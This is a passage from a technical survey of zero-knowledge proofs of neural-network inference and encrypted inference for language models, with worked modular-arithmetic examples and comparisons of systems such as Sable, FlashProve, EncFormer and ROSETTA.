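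The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 18 modulo 97. This matches 43 + 2 · 36 = 115, where 43 is the sum the server has to prove for h. The client can therefore still check the sum, but the random coefficients of m hide those of h. The server must also mask the weight value at the end of the sum-check, for example by adding to the extension a random polynomial that is zero at all the 0/1 points.

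### Lookup arguments for ReLU and rounding

ReLU is hard to write as a polynomial, but for 8-bit numbers it fits in a table of 256 rows, including (−5, 0) and (12, 12). The server can prove that it applied ReLU correctly by proving that every input-output pair it used is a row of this table. A *lookup argument* proves this for billions of pairs at once.

Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Suppose the table contains the numbers 0 to 3 and the server looked up 2, 3 and 2. It commits to how often it used each row: the 2 twice, the 3 once and the others never. If all the lookups are in the table, the following equation holds for every Z:

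1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The client tests it at a random point. Modulo 97, 1/10 is 68 because 10 · 68 = 680 leaves a remainder of 1, and 1/9 is 54. At Z = 12, both sides equal 68 + 54 + 68 = 190, which reduces to 93. If the server had replaced the last 2 with a 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would be 68 + 54 + 14 = 136, which reduces to 39. Whatever counts the server commits to, the two sides can't agree for every Z, so the client almost always catches the false entry by choosing Z at random.

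Pairs such as (12, 12) work the same way once the client draws another random number β and combines each pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy. The server uses a GKR proof to add up billions of fractions so that the client doesn't have to.

Lookups also remove the limit of about four layers in SafetyNets, because a server that can prove a division correct can rescale its numbers after each layer. In the earlier example, the product of 0.37 and 0.8 came to 19,475, and dividing by 256 gave a quotient of 76 and a remainder of 19. The client can check that 256 · 76 + 19 = 19,475, but a quotient of 5 with a remainder of 18,195 would satisfy the same equation. Looking up the remainder in a table of the numbers 0 to 255 rules out the second answer. Softmax needs one table for the exponential function and another for reciprocals, which replace the division. Jolt, a proof system for ordinary programs,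 uses lookups in tables with a regular structure, and *Jolt Atlas* adapts these lookups for neural networks.

The number of lookups must stay below the prime p. In the toy example, 97 copies of the same false value would contribute 97/(Z − a), which is zero modulo 97, so the test would miss them. Sable's prime is about 2 billion, but one proof for a text of 16,384 tokens needs 720 billion lookups. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and counts each group separately.

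Sable needs 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, about 26 million per token. Its 32-billion-parameter model performs roughly 1,200 multiplications per lookup, yet lookups, commitments and the equations that link them account for almost all the proving time.

### Replacing the client's challenges with a hash

The *Fiat–Shamir transformation* removes the client from the exchange. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) defines it as replacing each of the client's messages, or challenges, with a hash of the statement and all messages so far. The server computes the challenges itself and sends a single proof. It can't choose a convenient challenge directly, because changing any earlier message also changes the hash.

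Without this step, proving a large model's inference over the internet would be impractical. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 challenges. If each required a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the client and server would spend about 14 hours waiting. The step also lets people who weren't present check the finished proof, such as an auditor a year later.

The drawback is that the server can retry in private until a false proof passes. Sable limits the chance of success to about 2^−103.4 per hash evaluation, so even 2^64 evaluations would have about a 1 in 700 billion chance of success. Of those 103 bits, 30 come from a *proof of work*, a puzzle that takes about a billion hash evaluations to solve. The server must solve it again for each attempt, so an honest server, which needs only one attempt, solves it once.

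These figures assume that the hash function behaves like a *random oracle*, which returns a random number for each new input. A real hash function, however, is a public program that both the server and the computation being proved can run.

### A valid proof of a false result

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this difference to attack a standard proof system that combines GKR, a polynomial commitment and Fiat–Shamir. Earlier counterexamples to Fiat–Shamir used protocols designed to fail, but this proof system was in practical use.

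Suppose the server falsely claims that a circuit's output is (0, 0), whose extension is zero everywhere. The first challenge, r, is a hash of public data and the server's commitment to its secret input. These are available before the circuit runs, so a specially built circuit can compute r itself and output (r, r − 1). The extension of this true output is r − q, which is zero at q = r, the point where the verifier compares it with the claimed result. If r is 10, for instance, the circuit outputs (10, 9), whose extension, 10 − q, matches that of (0, 0) at q = 10.

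The claim that remains after the comparison is true, so the server can follow the protocol honestly from then on and pass every later check. A larger field doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on chance. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but allows a valid proof of a chosen false output. Testing the circuit on sample inputs therefore can't reveal this weakness.

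SafetyNets avoids the attack because its client draws the challenge q only after the server has sent the result, so no circuit could have computed q in advance. The client also has the network, so the server can't replace it with a rewritten version.

In newer systems, it matters who chooses the computation. *Sable* requires a public registry to publish a digest of everything outside the weights, including the network layout and lookup tables. The first challenge depends on this digest, which must never come from the server. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the digests, so the server cannot use a specially built circuit.

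A provider that keeps its weights secret still chooses billions of them after it knows the hash function, and a large network could in principle evaluate a hash. But the original attack would be much harder to repeat against Sable, because the challenges also depend on commitments to the values inside the network. The network would have to hash its own intermediate values, including those it produces while hashing. Sable's security theorem doesn't rule out such an attack, because it models the hash as a random oracle.

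An auditor whose machine is next to the server can also still use live challenges. With a round-trip delay of 0.1 milliseconds, 506,000 challenges would add about 51 seconds.

### From convolutions to whole replies

zkCNN applied sum-check to convolutional networks in 2021, and zkLLM followed in 2024 with a lookup argument and a special protocol for attention, the step in which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. By the figures in *Sable*, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after a one-time commitment of 986 seconds.

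*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a proof of inference for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. This was 185 times as fast as ZKML, an earlier system that translates networks into general-purpose circuits.

A language model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Proving every step separately repeats most of the work. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving the text after the model has finished it. In a Transformer like GPT-2, no position can use information from later positions, so a single pass over the finished text computes the model's prediction at every position. The server proves this pass and shows that each token follows from the prediction at the previous position.

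zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token to prove a 512-token GPT-2 text, and checking the whole proof takes 0.42 seconds. The reported speedup over zkGPT is 767-fold, which implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT, whereas zkGPT's own paper reports 25 seconds. The comparison probably counts a separate zkGPT proof for each token over a longer text. zkAgent also covers tools that the model calls, such as a web service, by attaching a proof that the tool returned the text the model read. Proving a session with a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds.

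*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished text instead of repeating the generation inside the proof. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (about 0.34 seconds per token) and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google (about 0.70 seconds per token). Spreading the work over several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Gailly and colleagues say DeepProve is 20 to 60 times as fast as earlier work, although its speed on GPT-2 is close to zkAgent's. The speedups reported for the two systems evidently have different baselines, so the times per token are a better comparison.

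### Sable and FlashProve

Sable and FlashProve extended proofs of this kind to models that companies might serve. Sable proves inference for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. This takes 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens, or 22.6 milliseconds per token. At 16,384 tokens, the time per token rises only to 24.3 milliseconds, although attention then makes up about half of the work.

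FlashProve's test model is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its weights for each token (about 17 billion of 400 billion). On one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, FlashProve proves 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second. The only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
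|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | – | 2.36 s for the 7-billion model |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | – | 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s for 512 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | – | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | 0.70 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
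| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one core |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s for 16,384 tokens | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s on one core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 GPU and 24 cores | 223 s for 24 × 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |

Sable's proofs have an overhead factor of 41 to 50 over inference in its own serving software, which runs the integer version of the model. The factor is about 90 for 4,096 tokens when the baseline is SGLang, a widely used serving program, running the same model in an 8-bit floating-point format. FlashProve's overhead factor of 72 to 94 per GPU also uses fast 8-bit serving as its baseline, so the two systems differ less than their headline figures do. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the Sable proof for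 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use to choose among likely tokens. A server can also cut a reply short and still prove the shorter one. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random choices, which depend on a number the client supplies. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about a seventh the size of Sable's.

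Both systems require the provider to serve an integer version of the model, because floating-point results can change with the order of additions, and one changed token affects all that follow. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection, compared with 95.5% for ordinary 8-bit floating-point quantization. The loss on question-answering tests is smaller, with accuracy falling from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

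Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that proofs should cover the floating-point model that providers actually run. His design records the computation, checks a random sample of its steps and accepts small rounding differences. This weakens the guarantee, and with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song considers this acceptable because common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly every step.

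A flaw in the checking program could also let false proofs through. Anthropic and its collaborators wrote a second, slower checking program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their security theorem. It gave the same results as the fast version on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

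### What the proof still reveals

Hiding the weights usually leaves the architecture visible. A sum-check over a table with 2,048 rows takes 11 rounds, so a client checking the proof needs to know roughly how large each table is and how the layers fit together. In Sable, the client also needs the biases and rounding constants, because she uses them directly in her calculations.

A provider can hide exact sizes by padding the tables up to a public maximum, but must then prove the padding as well. Song aims to conceal the number and width of a model's layers, its number format, and whether it is a mixture of experts. His current design still fixes the rough dimensions of ordinary models and leaves hiding the type of architecture to future work.

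System prompts, the hidden instructions that a provider puts before the client's text, create a similar problem. Sable's client has to see the whole text that the model read, so she rejects a proof if the beginning of that text is hidden. In Song's design, the provider can commit to the system prompt and prove that it used this prompt without revealing it to the client.

A missing proof can reveal information about a secret model. If a provider serves a floating-point model but proves an integer version, the two will sometimes disagree, and the provider then can't produce a proof. Whether they disagree depends on values inside the network. Song argues that a client who sends enough prompts could use the pattern of failures to distinguish one secret model from another, even if every proof she receives is perfectly zero-knowledge. Serving the integer version avoids these disagreements. Sable's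 integer model is undefined if a value leaves its permitted range, but this didn't happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 texts written to provoke it.

None of these proofs hides the client's prompt from the server.

### What a commitment doesn't show

A commitment is a digest of some weights, and the provider says which model they belong to. Anyone can check this for an open model by downloading the weights and recomputing the digest. But a provider that keeps its weights secret could commit to last year's model, or to one with the same architecture that was cheaper to train, and advertise it as the latest. Every proof would be valid, but the client would know only that her reply came from the weights behind the digest.

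That is still useful if somebody has tested those weights. The hospital could commit to its retina network and let a regulator measure its accuracy, with a proof for each test image. The regulator would then publish the digest, and a patient could check that her diagnosis came from the same network. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies the same idea to routing services that secretly substitute a model and to attackers who tamper with its replies. zkCNN could already prove a secret network's accuracy on a set of test images, as well as single predictions.

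The digest has to be public and the same for everyone. Otherwise the provider could give the regulator one digest and the patient another, each with valid proofs.

Sable's protection against wrap-around assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this directly in an open model, but the provider of a secret model would have to prove it once per release, with about 33 billion lookups. That is less than 5% of the lookups in a single proof for 16,384 tokens. Sable doesn't yet include this step.

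## Encrypted inference after Gazelle

A client who wants to keep her prompt secret still needs encryption of the kind Gazelle uses. Since 2018, researchers have made it much faster, first for image classifiers and then for Transformers. In 2026, a single H100 GPU could process an encrypted text of 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, in about six minutes. An interactive protocol could process a text of the same length with BERT, a much smaller model, in about two minutes. Without encryption, BERT takes 4.5 milliseconds.

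### Delphi's offline phase

Gazelle's server multiplies its weights by the encrypted input while the client waits. In Delphi, Mishra and colleagues moved this multiplication to the offline phase by using a random vector in place of the input, as MiniONN does. When the real input arrives, the server works only with masked, unencrypted numbers, and the two parties then hold shares of the layer's output.

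Mo and colleagues describe a garbled circuit that adds the shares, applies ReLU and subtracts the random vector that the client prepared for the next layer. The server receives the result, which is the masked input for that layer, so the client doesn't have to encrypt anything online.

Delphi also replaces some of the ReLUs with squaring, and a planning program chooses which ones. To multiply hidden numbers, the parties use a *Beaver triple*, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, prepared in advance and held as shares. For example, to multiply x = 12 by y = 5 modulo 97, they might use a = 20, b = 30 and c = 600, which is 18 modulo 97. They reveal x − a = −8 and y − b = −25, which look random because neither party knows a or b. The product is c − 8b − 25a + 200, which they can compute on their shares. It equals 18 − 240 − 500 + 200 = −522, which is 60 modulo 97,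 the same as 12 × 5. The parties exchange only a few numbers for this multiplication, while a garbled ReLU takes several kilobytes of traffic.

Mishra and colleagues report 22 times lower prediction latency and about nine times less traffic than the best earlier system. The server must still do the homomorphic work in advance for every input, but it can prepare all the layers at once because their random vectors don't depend on each other. Mo and colleagues gave each layer its own processor core, which cut the time for this work on ResNet-18 from 1,080 seconds to 141.

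### Comparisons without garbled circuits

*CrypTFlow2* (2020) describes how to compute ReLU with oblivious transfer instead of garbled circuits. The parties hold shares that add up to the hidden value modulo a power of two. With eight bits, the server's share might be 200 and the client's 51. They add up to 251, which represents −5.

The sign is the top bit of the sum, which depends on the top bits of the two shares, 1 and 0, and on whether the remaining bits, worth 72 and 51, add up to at least 128 and produce a carry. A carry occurs only if the client's 51 is greater than 127 − 72 = 55. The two parties therefore have to compare a number that only the client knows with one that only the server knows.

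The parties split both numbers into blocks of four bits, so 51 becomes (3, 3) and 55 becomes (3, 7). For each block, the server prepares 16 short messages, one for each possible value of the client's block. Each message holds two masked bits, one for "greater than the server's block" and one for "equal to it". The client uses oblivious transfer to get the message for its block, which gives the parties shares of both answers. They then combine the blocks using the rule that the client's number is greater if its high block is greater, or if the high blocks are equal and its low block is greater. Neither is true here, so there is no carry and the value is negative.

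These messages are far shorter than the 32 bytes a garbled AND gate takes, but combining the blocks adds rounds. The same comparisons make exact division possible. If the parties hold 15 as 7 + 8 and each divides their share by 5 and rounds down, they get 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 3. CrypTFlow2 computes the correction with three comparisons. On the benchmarks of earlier systems, it used about a tenth of their traffic and ran 20 to 30 times as fast.

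Huang, Lu and colleagues published Cheetah in 2022. It uses a newer kind of oblivious transfer with much less traffic, and it avoids Gazelle's slowest encrypted operation, rotation, by putting numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial instead of slots. The input (5, 6) becomes 5 + 6X. The server writes each row of W backwards and gets 2 + X + 4X² + 3X³. The product of the two polynomials is

10 + 17X + 26X² + 39X³ + 18X⁴,

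which contains both outputs, 17 and 39, after a single multiplication. The other coefficients would reveal information about the weights, so the server has to remove or mask them.

Cheetah ran ResNet-50 over a wide-area connection in under 2.5 minutes with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. It was about 5.6 times as fast as CrypTFlow2, which needed 12.9 times as much traffic. Gazelle's garbled circuits for the same network would take up about 68 gigabytes.

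### Why Transformers are harder

A Transformer represents each token by a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. The attention step computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score for how much the second token matters to the first. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the values is the output for the first token. In matrix form, the step is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key.

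In an image classifier, the server knows one factor of every product in a linear layer because it has the weights. In a transformer, the queries, keys and values all depend on the client's text, so attention multiplies two matrices that are both hidden from the server. Gazelle's additively homomorphic encryption can't do this. The parties can instead use Beaver triples, or a scheme in which the server multiplies two ciphertexts. Decrypting the product of two ciphertexts involves the square of the secret key, and the server needs extra key material from the client to convert the product back to the usual form.

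Long texts make this worse because every token has a score for every other token. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 12 attention *heads* that run in parallel. A text of 128 tokens therefore produces 2.4 million scores, and a text twice as long would produce four times as many. The network also applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to 4.7 million values. Even if each GELU needed no more traffic than one of Gazelle's ReLUs, the total would be 33 gigabytes. Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, needs an inverse square root. Das and colleagues point out that the most demanding step depends on the method. GELU causes the most traffic in interactive protocols, while the inverse square root needs the longest chain of multiplications under homomorphic encryption.

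Iron (2022) was an early system to apply Gazelle's division of labour to BERT. It packed matrix products more compactly and used special protocols for softmax, GELU and normalisation. BOLT (2024) improved the packing and approximated GELU with a few polynomial pieces. BumbleBee (2025) reduced the traffic for both matrix products and activation functions enough to run a model with 7 billion parameters. According to Das and colleagues, generating each token took 832 seconds on ordinary processors and used 5.6 gigabytes of traffic.

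### EncFormer

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also combines homomorphic encryption for matrix products with interactive protocols for the other steps. It uses CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers. With a scale of 100, CKKS stores 1.2 as 120 and 0.5 as 50. Their product is 6,000, and dividing by 100 gives 60, which represents 0.6. The ciphertext modulus is a product of many primes, and each division uses up one of them. The number of primes left therefore limits how many more multiplications the server can do in a row.

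EncFormer saves the most when data moves between ciphertexts and shares. Each CKKS slot can hold a complex number, but earlier hybrid systems used only its real part for these transfers. Zhu and colleagues put a second vector in the imaginary part, so (5, 6) and (7, 8) are sent together as (5 + 7i, 6 + 8i). The server also drops primes it no longer needs before it sends a ciphertext. Together, these changes cut the traffic for converting two vectors from 21 to 6.4 megabytes. The server arranges the results of each step in the order the next step needs. For BERT-base's attention products, this layout takes about 2,200 rotations, compared with 35,000 in BOLT.

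Much of the remaining saving comes from simplifying the model. EncFormer replaces softmax with (x + c)⁵/R, where c and R are fixed public numbers, so the parties need only three successive multiplications, for the second, fourth and fifth powers. Its layer normalisation divides by a fixed number instead of one computed from the data, so each party can do the division on its own share. For GELU, the server computes two polynomials under encryption, and the parties then use comparisons to select one of the polynomials, zero or x as the output.

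The table gives the results for BERT-base with 128 tokens. BLB is another hybrid system, from 2025.

| System | Time at 1 gigabit per second, 0.3 ms delay | Time at 100 megabits per second, 80 ms delay | Online interactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 15.5 min | 122.7 min | 63.6 GB |
| BumbleBee | 4.3 min | 21.3 min | 5.8 GB |
| BLB | 2.5 min | 13.2 min | 3.0 GB |
| EncFormer | 2.1 min | 8.9 min | 2.2 GB |

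Averaged over three models, EncFormer's traffic is 30.4 times lower than BOLT's, 2.6 times lower than BumbleBee's and 1.4 times lower than BLB's. These figures leave out the ciphertexts that carry data into and out of the interactive steps. Zhu and colleagues estimate that including them adds about 10%. That seems too low, because BERT-base needs 864 such ciphertexts, which would take up at least 0.9 gigabytes by the paper's size formula.

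The paper counts seven interactive rounds per layer, or 84 in all. These rounds must contain many smaller exchanges, because raising the delay from 4 to 80 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second adds 4.3 minutes, which corresponds to about 3,400 round trips.

Zhu and colleagues measured all computing times on an A100 GPU, including those for the interactive steps, and calculated the network delays. A client using a phone would presumably wait longer. For GPT-2, one pass over 64 tokens, which predicts one new token, took 1.6 minutes on the fast network.

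Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.8% on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and from 72.6% to 70.0% on RTE, a test of logical inference. RTE has only 277 examples, so the drop is seven correct answers. On SST-2, the model with the simplified functions scored 92.1% without encryption, so the simplification and the encrypted run each account for about half the loss. On RTE, it scored 69.4% without encryption, slightly less than with it. The model owner also has to retrain the model for each task.

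### Bootstrapping

EncFormer gets fresh ciphertexts from the client, as Gazelle does. A server that works alone must bootstrap a ciphertext that has used up its primes before it can continue computing on it.

Suppose the modulus has shrunk to 1,000 and the hidden value is 12. The server can treat the same ciphertext as if it had a much larger modulus, but decryption would then give 12 plus an unknown multiple of 1,000, for example 3,012. To get rid of the 3,000, the server has to compute the remainder modulo 1,000 without seeing the number. A remainder isn't a polynomial, but it repeats at regular intervals, as a sine wave does, and polynomials can approximate a sine. In this example,

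(1,000/2π) · sin(2π · 3,012/1,000) = 11.99.

The server now has an encryption of almost the same value with a large modulus. The small difference is one reason CKKS results are approximate.

Bootstrapping itself takes many multiplications. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 15 levels of multiplication for it, which leaves 13 for the neural network. To see how much time bootstrapping adds, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt EncFormer with the same encryption library as two non-interactive systems, THOR and Powerformer, and compared it with their published figures. On BERT-base, THOR took 623 seconds, including 338 for bootstrapping, and Powerformer took 344, including 104 for bootstrapping. EncFormer took 180 seconds on a fast network connection and 218 on the slowest.

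### Llama 3 8B without interaction

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, which runs all 32 layers of the model on encrypted data. The client turns the prompt into vectors, encrypts them and can then disconnect until the result is ready. One pass over 128 tokens took 366.4 seconds on an H100 and used 58.9 gibibytes of GPU memory.

Themis starts by computing softmax on scores small enough for a simple polynomial to approximate the exponential well. It then doubles the scores repeatedly. After each doubling, the server gets the new softmax by squaring each of the previous weights and dividing by the sum of the squares. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.4) become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by 0.52 gives (0.69, 0.31). Most layers need two doublings and the last needs five. The division still requires an approximation, but only for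 one number per row of scores.

Such approximations are accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues measured the range of values in ordinary text and added a 20% margin, but an unusual prompt could still produce values outside it. With the polynomials but no encryption, perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short samples. The paper has only placeholders for the perplexity of the encrypted model. In a separate test, three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

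Fan and colleagues also don't report traffic. The prompt's 128 vectors of 4,096 numbers would fill 16 ciphertexts, or about 640 megabytes at full size. The client also has to send evaluation keys, which she can reuse.

The 366 seconds cover reading the prompt. A language model then has to run again for each further token. Yu and colleagues designed ROSETTA for this stage. On an A100, generating one token with Llama 3 8B took 5.2 minutes after 512 tokens of text and 6.8 minutes after about 8,000. A 100-token reply would therefore take more than eight hours, not counting time to read the prompt. Themis reads 128 tokens in about the time ROSETTA takes to generate one. The hardware and methods differ, but a likely reason is that a single token leaves many slots empty.

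ROSETTA handles such small amounts of data by switching to TFHE, an encryption scheme that works on single numbers. TFHE's *programmable bootstrapping* refreshes a ciphertext and looks up its value in a table at the same time. The server stores the table as the coefficients of a polynomial, say (6, 7, 3, 5), and rotates them by the encrypted index. An index of 2 moves the 3 to the front, and the server extracts it without learning which entry it was.

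A table of 2,048 entries gives only about 11 bits of precision, which is too coarse for the division in softmax. In ROSETTA, Yu and colleagues divide the range into segments, with shorter ones where the function is steep, and store a straight line instead of a constant in each table entry. In a small example where the correct value of 1/0.22 is 4.55, a table with four constants gives 2.96, while two segments with four lines each give 4.57. They keep the exponentials in CKKS, which can process thousands at once, and use TFHE only for the division. For 1,024 scores, combining the two schemes reduced the time for the exponentials and division from 44.1 seconds with CKKS alone to 22.2 seconds. In a simulation without encryption, ROSETTA's approximations raised Llama 3 8B's perplexity by an average of 1.6%.

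### Which speedups can be compared

The gains of Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah can't be multiplied to get a total improvement over Gazelle, because the tests used different neural networks, connections and definitions of overhead. Das and colleagues found the same problem with Transformers. They compared pairs of systems on eight points, including what each protocol hides, whom it protects against, how closely it follows the original model and which overhead it counts. Of 1,891 pairs, 395 have similar workloads, 277 of those also follow the model equally closely, and 58 of those also match on the opponent, the privacy guarantee and the overhead counted. Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, matches on all eight points, and even then the two papers differ on whether they include the client's preparation in the total time.

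BOLT and BumbleBee agree on six of the eight points. The other two are unknown because BOLT doesn't state whether its figures are averaged over a batch, and BumbleBee reports rounds only for individual components. The elevenfold drop in traffic from BOLT to BumbleBee is therefore plausible but uncertain. EncFormer's savings of 1.4 to 30.4 times are also uncertain because the figures for its competitors come from their own papers. Some of the savings also come from its simplified softmax. Das and colleagues found that better cryptography contributed to the results of 49 of the 62 systems but was not the only cause of the reported speedup in any of them.

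Comparisons are more reliable when the researchers run both systems themselves. To evaluate ROSETTA, Yu and colleagues rebuilt CacheMir, an earlier system that uses only CKKS, in the same software and ran both on the same machine. With Llama 3 8B on a GPU, ROSETTA was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as CacheMir.

Such tests still depend on how researchers rebuild the older system. Themis is 4.5 times as fast as a version of THOR that Fan and colleagues adapted to Llama. Their version encodes the weights again on every run, which takes most of its time in the layers with weights. THOR's designers, who worked with the much smaller BERT, treated encoding as preparation done before the run. Repeating it is reasonable for Llama, because storing all the encoded weights would take at least 7 terabytes, but the speedup is weak evidence about THOR's performance on BERT.

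### What the client learns about the network

Gazelle was designed to hide filter sizes and layer types from the client. Later systems mostly do not hide them. Zhu and colleagues assume that both parties know the architecture, as do Cheetah, BOLT, BumbleBee and BLB. In Delphi, the client needs at least the layer sizes to prepare random vectors.

| | EncFormer | Themis | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
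| Model | BERT-base | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B |
| Measured task | One pass over 128 tokens | One pass over 128 tokens | One generated token |
| GPU | A100 | H100 | A100 |
| Time | 2.1 to 8.9 min | 6.1 min | 5.2 to 6.8 min |
| Client's part during the run | Takes part in every layer | None | None |
| Weights hidden from the client | Yes | No, treated as public | Yes |
| Architecture visible to the client | Yes | Yes | Yes |

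Non-interactive systems could in principle hide more about the model, because the client doesn't take part in computing the layers, so she can't count them. She would still see the running time and the evaluation keys the server requires. In Themis she looks up the vectors for her tokens herself, so she needs the model's embedding table, which contains about half a billion of its eight billion weights. A provider with a secret model would have to give her this table or find a way to do the lookup under encryption.

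## Schemes that protect both the input and the result

Encrypted inference hides the client's prompt but gives her no evidence that the server ran the right model. Proofs of inference give her that evidence, but the server has to read the prompt to produce them. A proof about the encrypted computation would provide both guarantees, but producing one takes minutes even for a tiny network. If the weights are public, much lighter methods are available, and some add almost no work for the server.

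### Why the two guarantees don't add up

A client can't protect both the input and the result by running SafetyNets and Gazelle side by side. The Gazelle server can still multiply the encrypted input by arbitrary weights, and the SafetyNets server needs the unencrypted input to compute its round polynomials.

A lack of integrity can also destroy privacy. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) point out in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that a malicious server can return a ciphertext that decrypts correctly only under certain keys, then watch how the client reacts. In the toy scheme with the modulus 9,700, the ciphertext of 12 hides the number 1,203, which the client recovers by subtracting a · s. Suppose her key s is either 0 or 1, and the server adds 60 to a. She still gets 12 if s is 0, but if s is 1 she gets 1,143, which decrypts to 11. If she complains or repeats the request,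 she reveals that s is 1. Real keys contain thousands of small numbers, but researchers have developed practical attacks of this kind on all the major fully homomorphic schemes.

If the weights are secret, the server must also commit to them, as in FlashProve. Otherwise, as Viand and colleagues point out, the server could use good weights while the client tests it and worse ones afterwards.

### Proving every homomorphic operation

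The most direct way to protect both is for the server to prove that it performed the agreed operations on the ciphertexts. The client has the ciphertexts she sent, so she can check the proof without revealing her image. However, the encrypted computation is far larger than the original and hard to express in a proof system. Ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients, usually modulo a product of several primes, while most proof systems work modulo a single prime. The server also rounds or splits coefficients to control the noise, and proving these steps requires range checks.

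Viand and colleagues timed one multiplication and one addition on a ciphertext, followed by noise flooding to hide the server's numbers. The encrypted computation took 0.011 seconds. Proving it with Groth16, a widely used proof system, took 473 seconds, about 43,000 times as long, although the client could check the proof in 0.002 seconds. Running the same computation in an SGX enclave took 1.1 seconds.

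*Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system that works directly on the polynomials. The largest network tested has 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons with squaring as the activation, and two outputs, for 12,160 weights. The range checks took 5 minutes and 54 seconds on one processor thread. The proof of how the operations fit together adds 163 mebibytes. SafetyNets needs 8 kilobytes for a network with about a thousand times as many weights.

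This is still a large advance on their previous system, which would have taken at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads. One proof covers 4,096 inputs, which brings the range checks down to 0.09 seconds per input, but a patient with one image would have to wait for the whole proof. Cascudo and colleagues estimated the rest of the proving time from measurements of its parts, and they have not yet implemented the client's full check. Hiding the weights from the client would require a zero-knowledge version, which they leave to future work.

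### Public weights and two servers

If the weights are public, the server doesn't have to compute on ciphertexts. The client can hide her input by adding a random mask and later remove the mask's effect from the result, as Slalom's enclave does.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a scheme with two servers for a client who might have only a phone. Both servers may be malicious, but they must not collude. Neither learns anything about the client's prompt, and the client verifies the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. According to *Maverick*, whoever prepares this information must not collude with the servers either. The check uses group operations, as public-key cryptography does, and is secure only against servers with limited computing power.

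A simple construction has all these properties, although the published protocol may differ in its details. To multiply the matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by (5, 6), the client picks a random vector, say (3, 10), and sends it to one server. She subtracts it from (5, 6) and sends the difference, (2, −4), to the other. The servers return (23, 49) and (−6, −10), which add up to the correct result, (17, 39). Each server sees only random-looking numbers and does one ordinary multiplication, which would explain why Gupta and colleagues report no overhead for the servers beyond normal inference, although the client needs two of them.

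Slalom's enclave checked the same product with the secret vector (2, 3) by comparing 2 · 17 + 3 · 39 with 11 · 5 + 16 · 6. The model's owner can publish the numbers 2, 3, 11 and 16 in disguise, as powers of 16 modulo 389. These powers are 256, 206, 344 and 169. The client then computes

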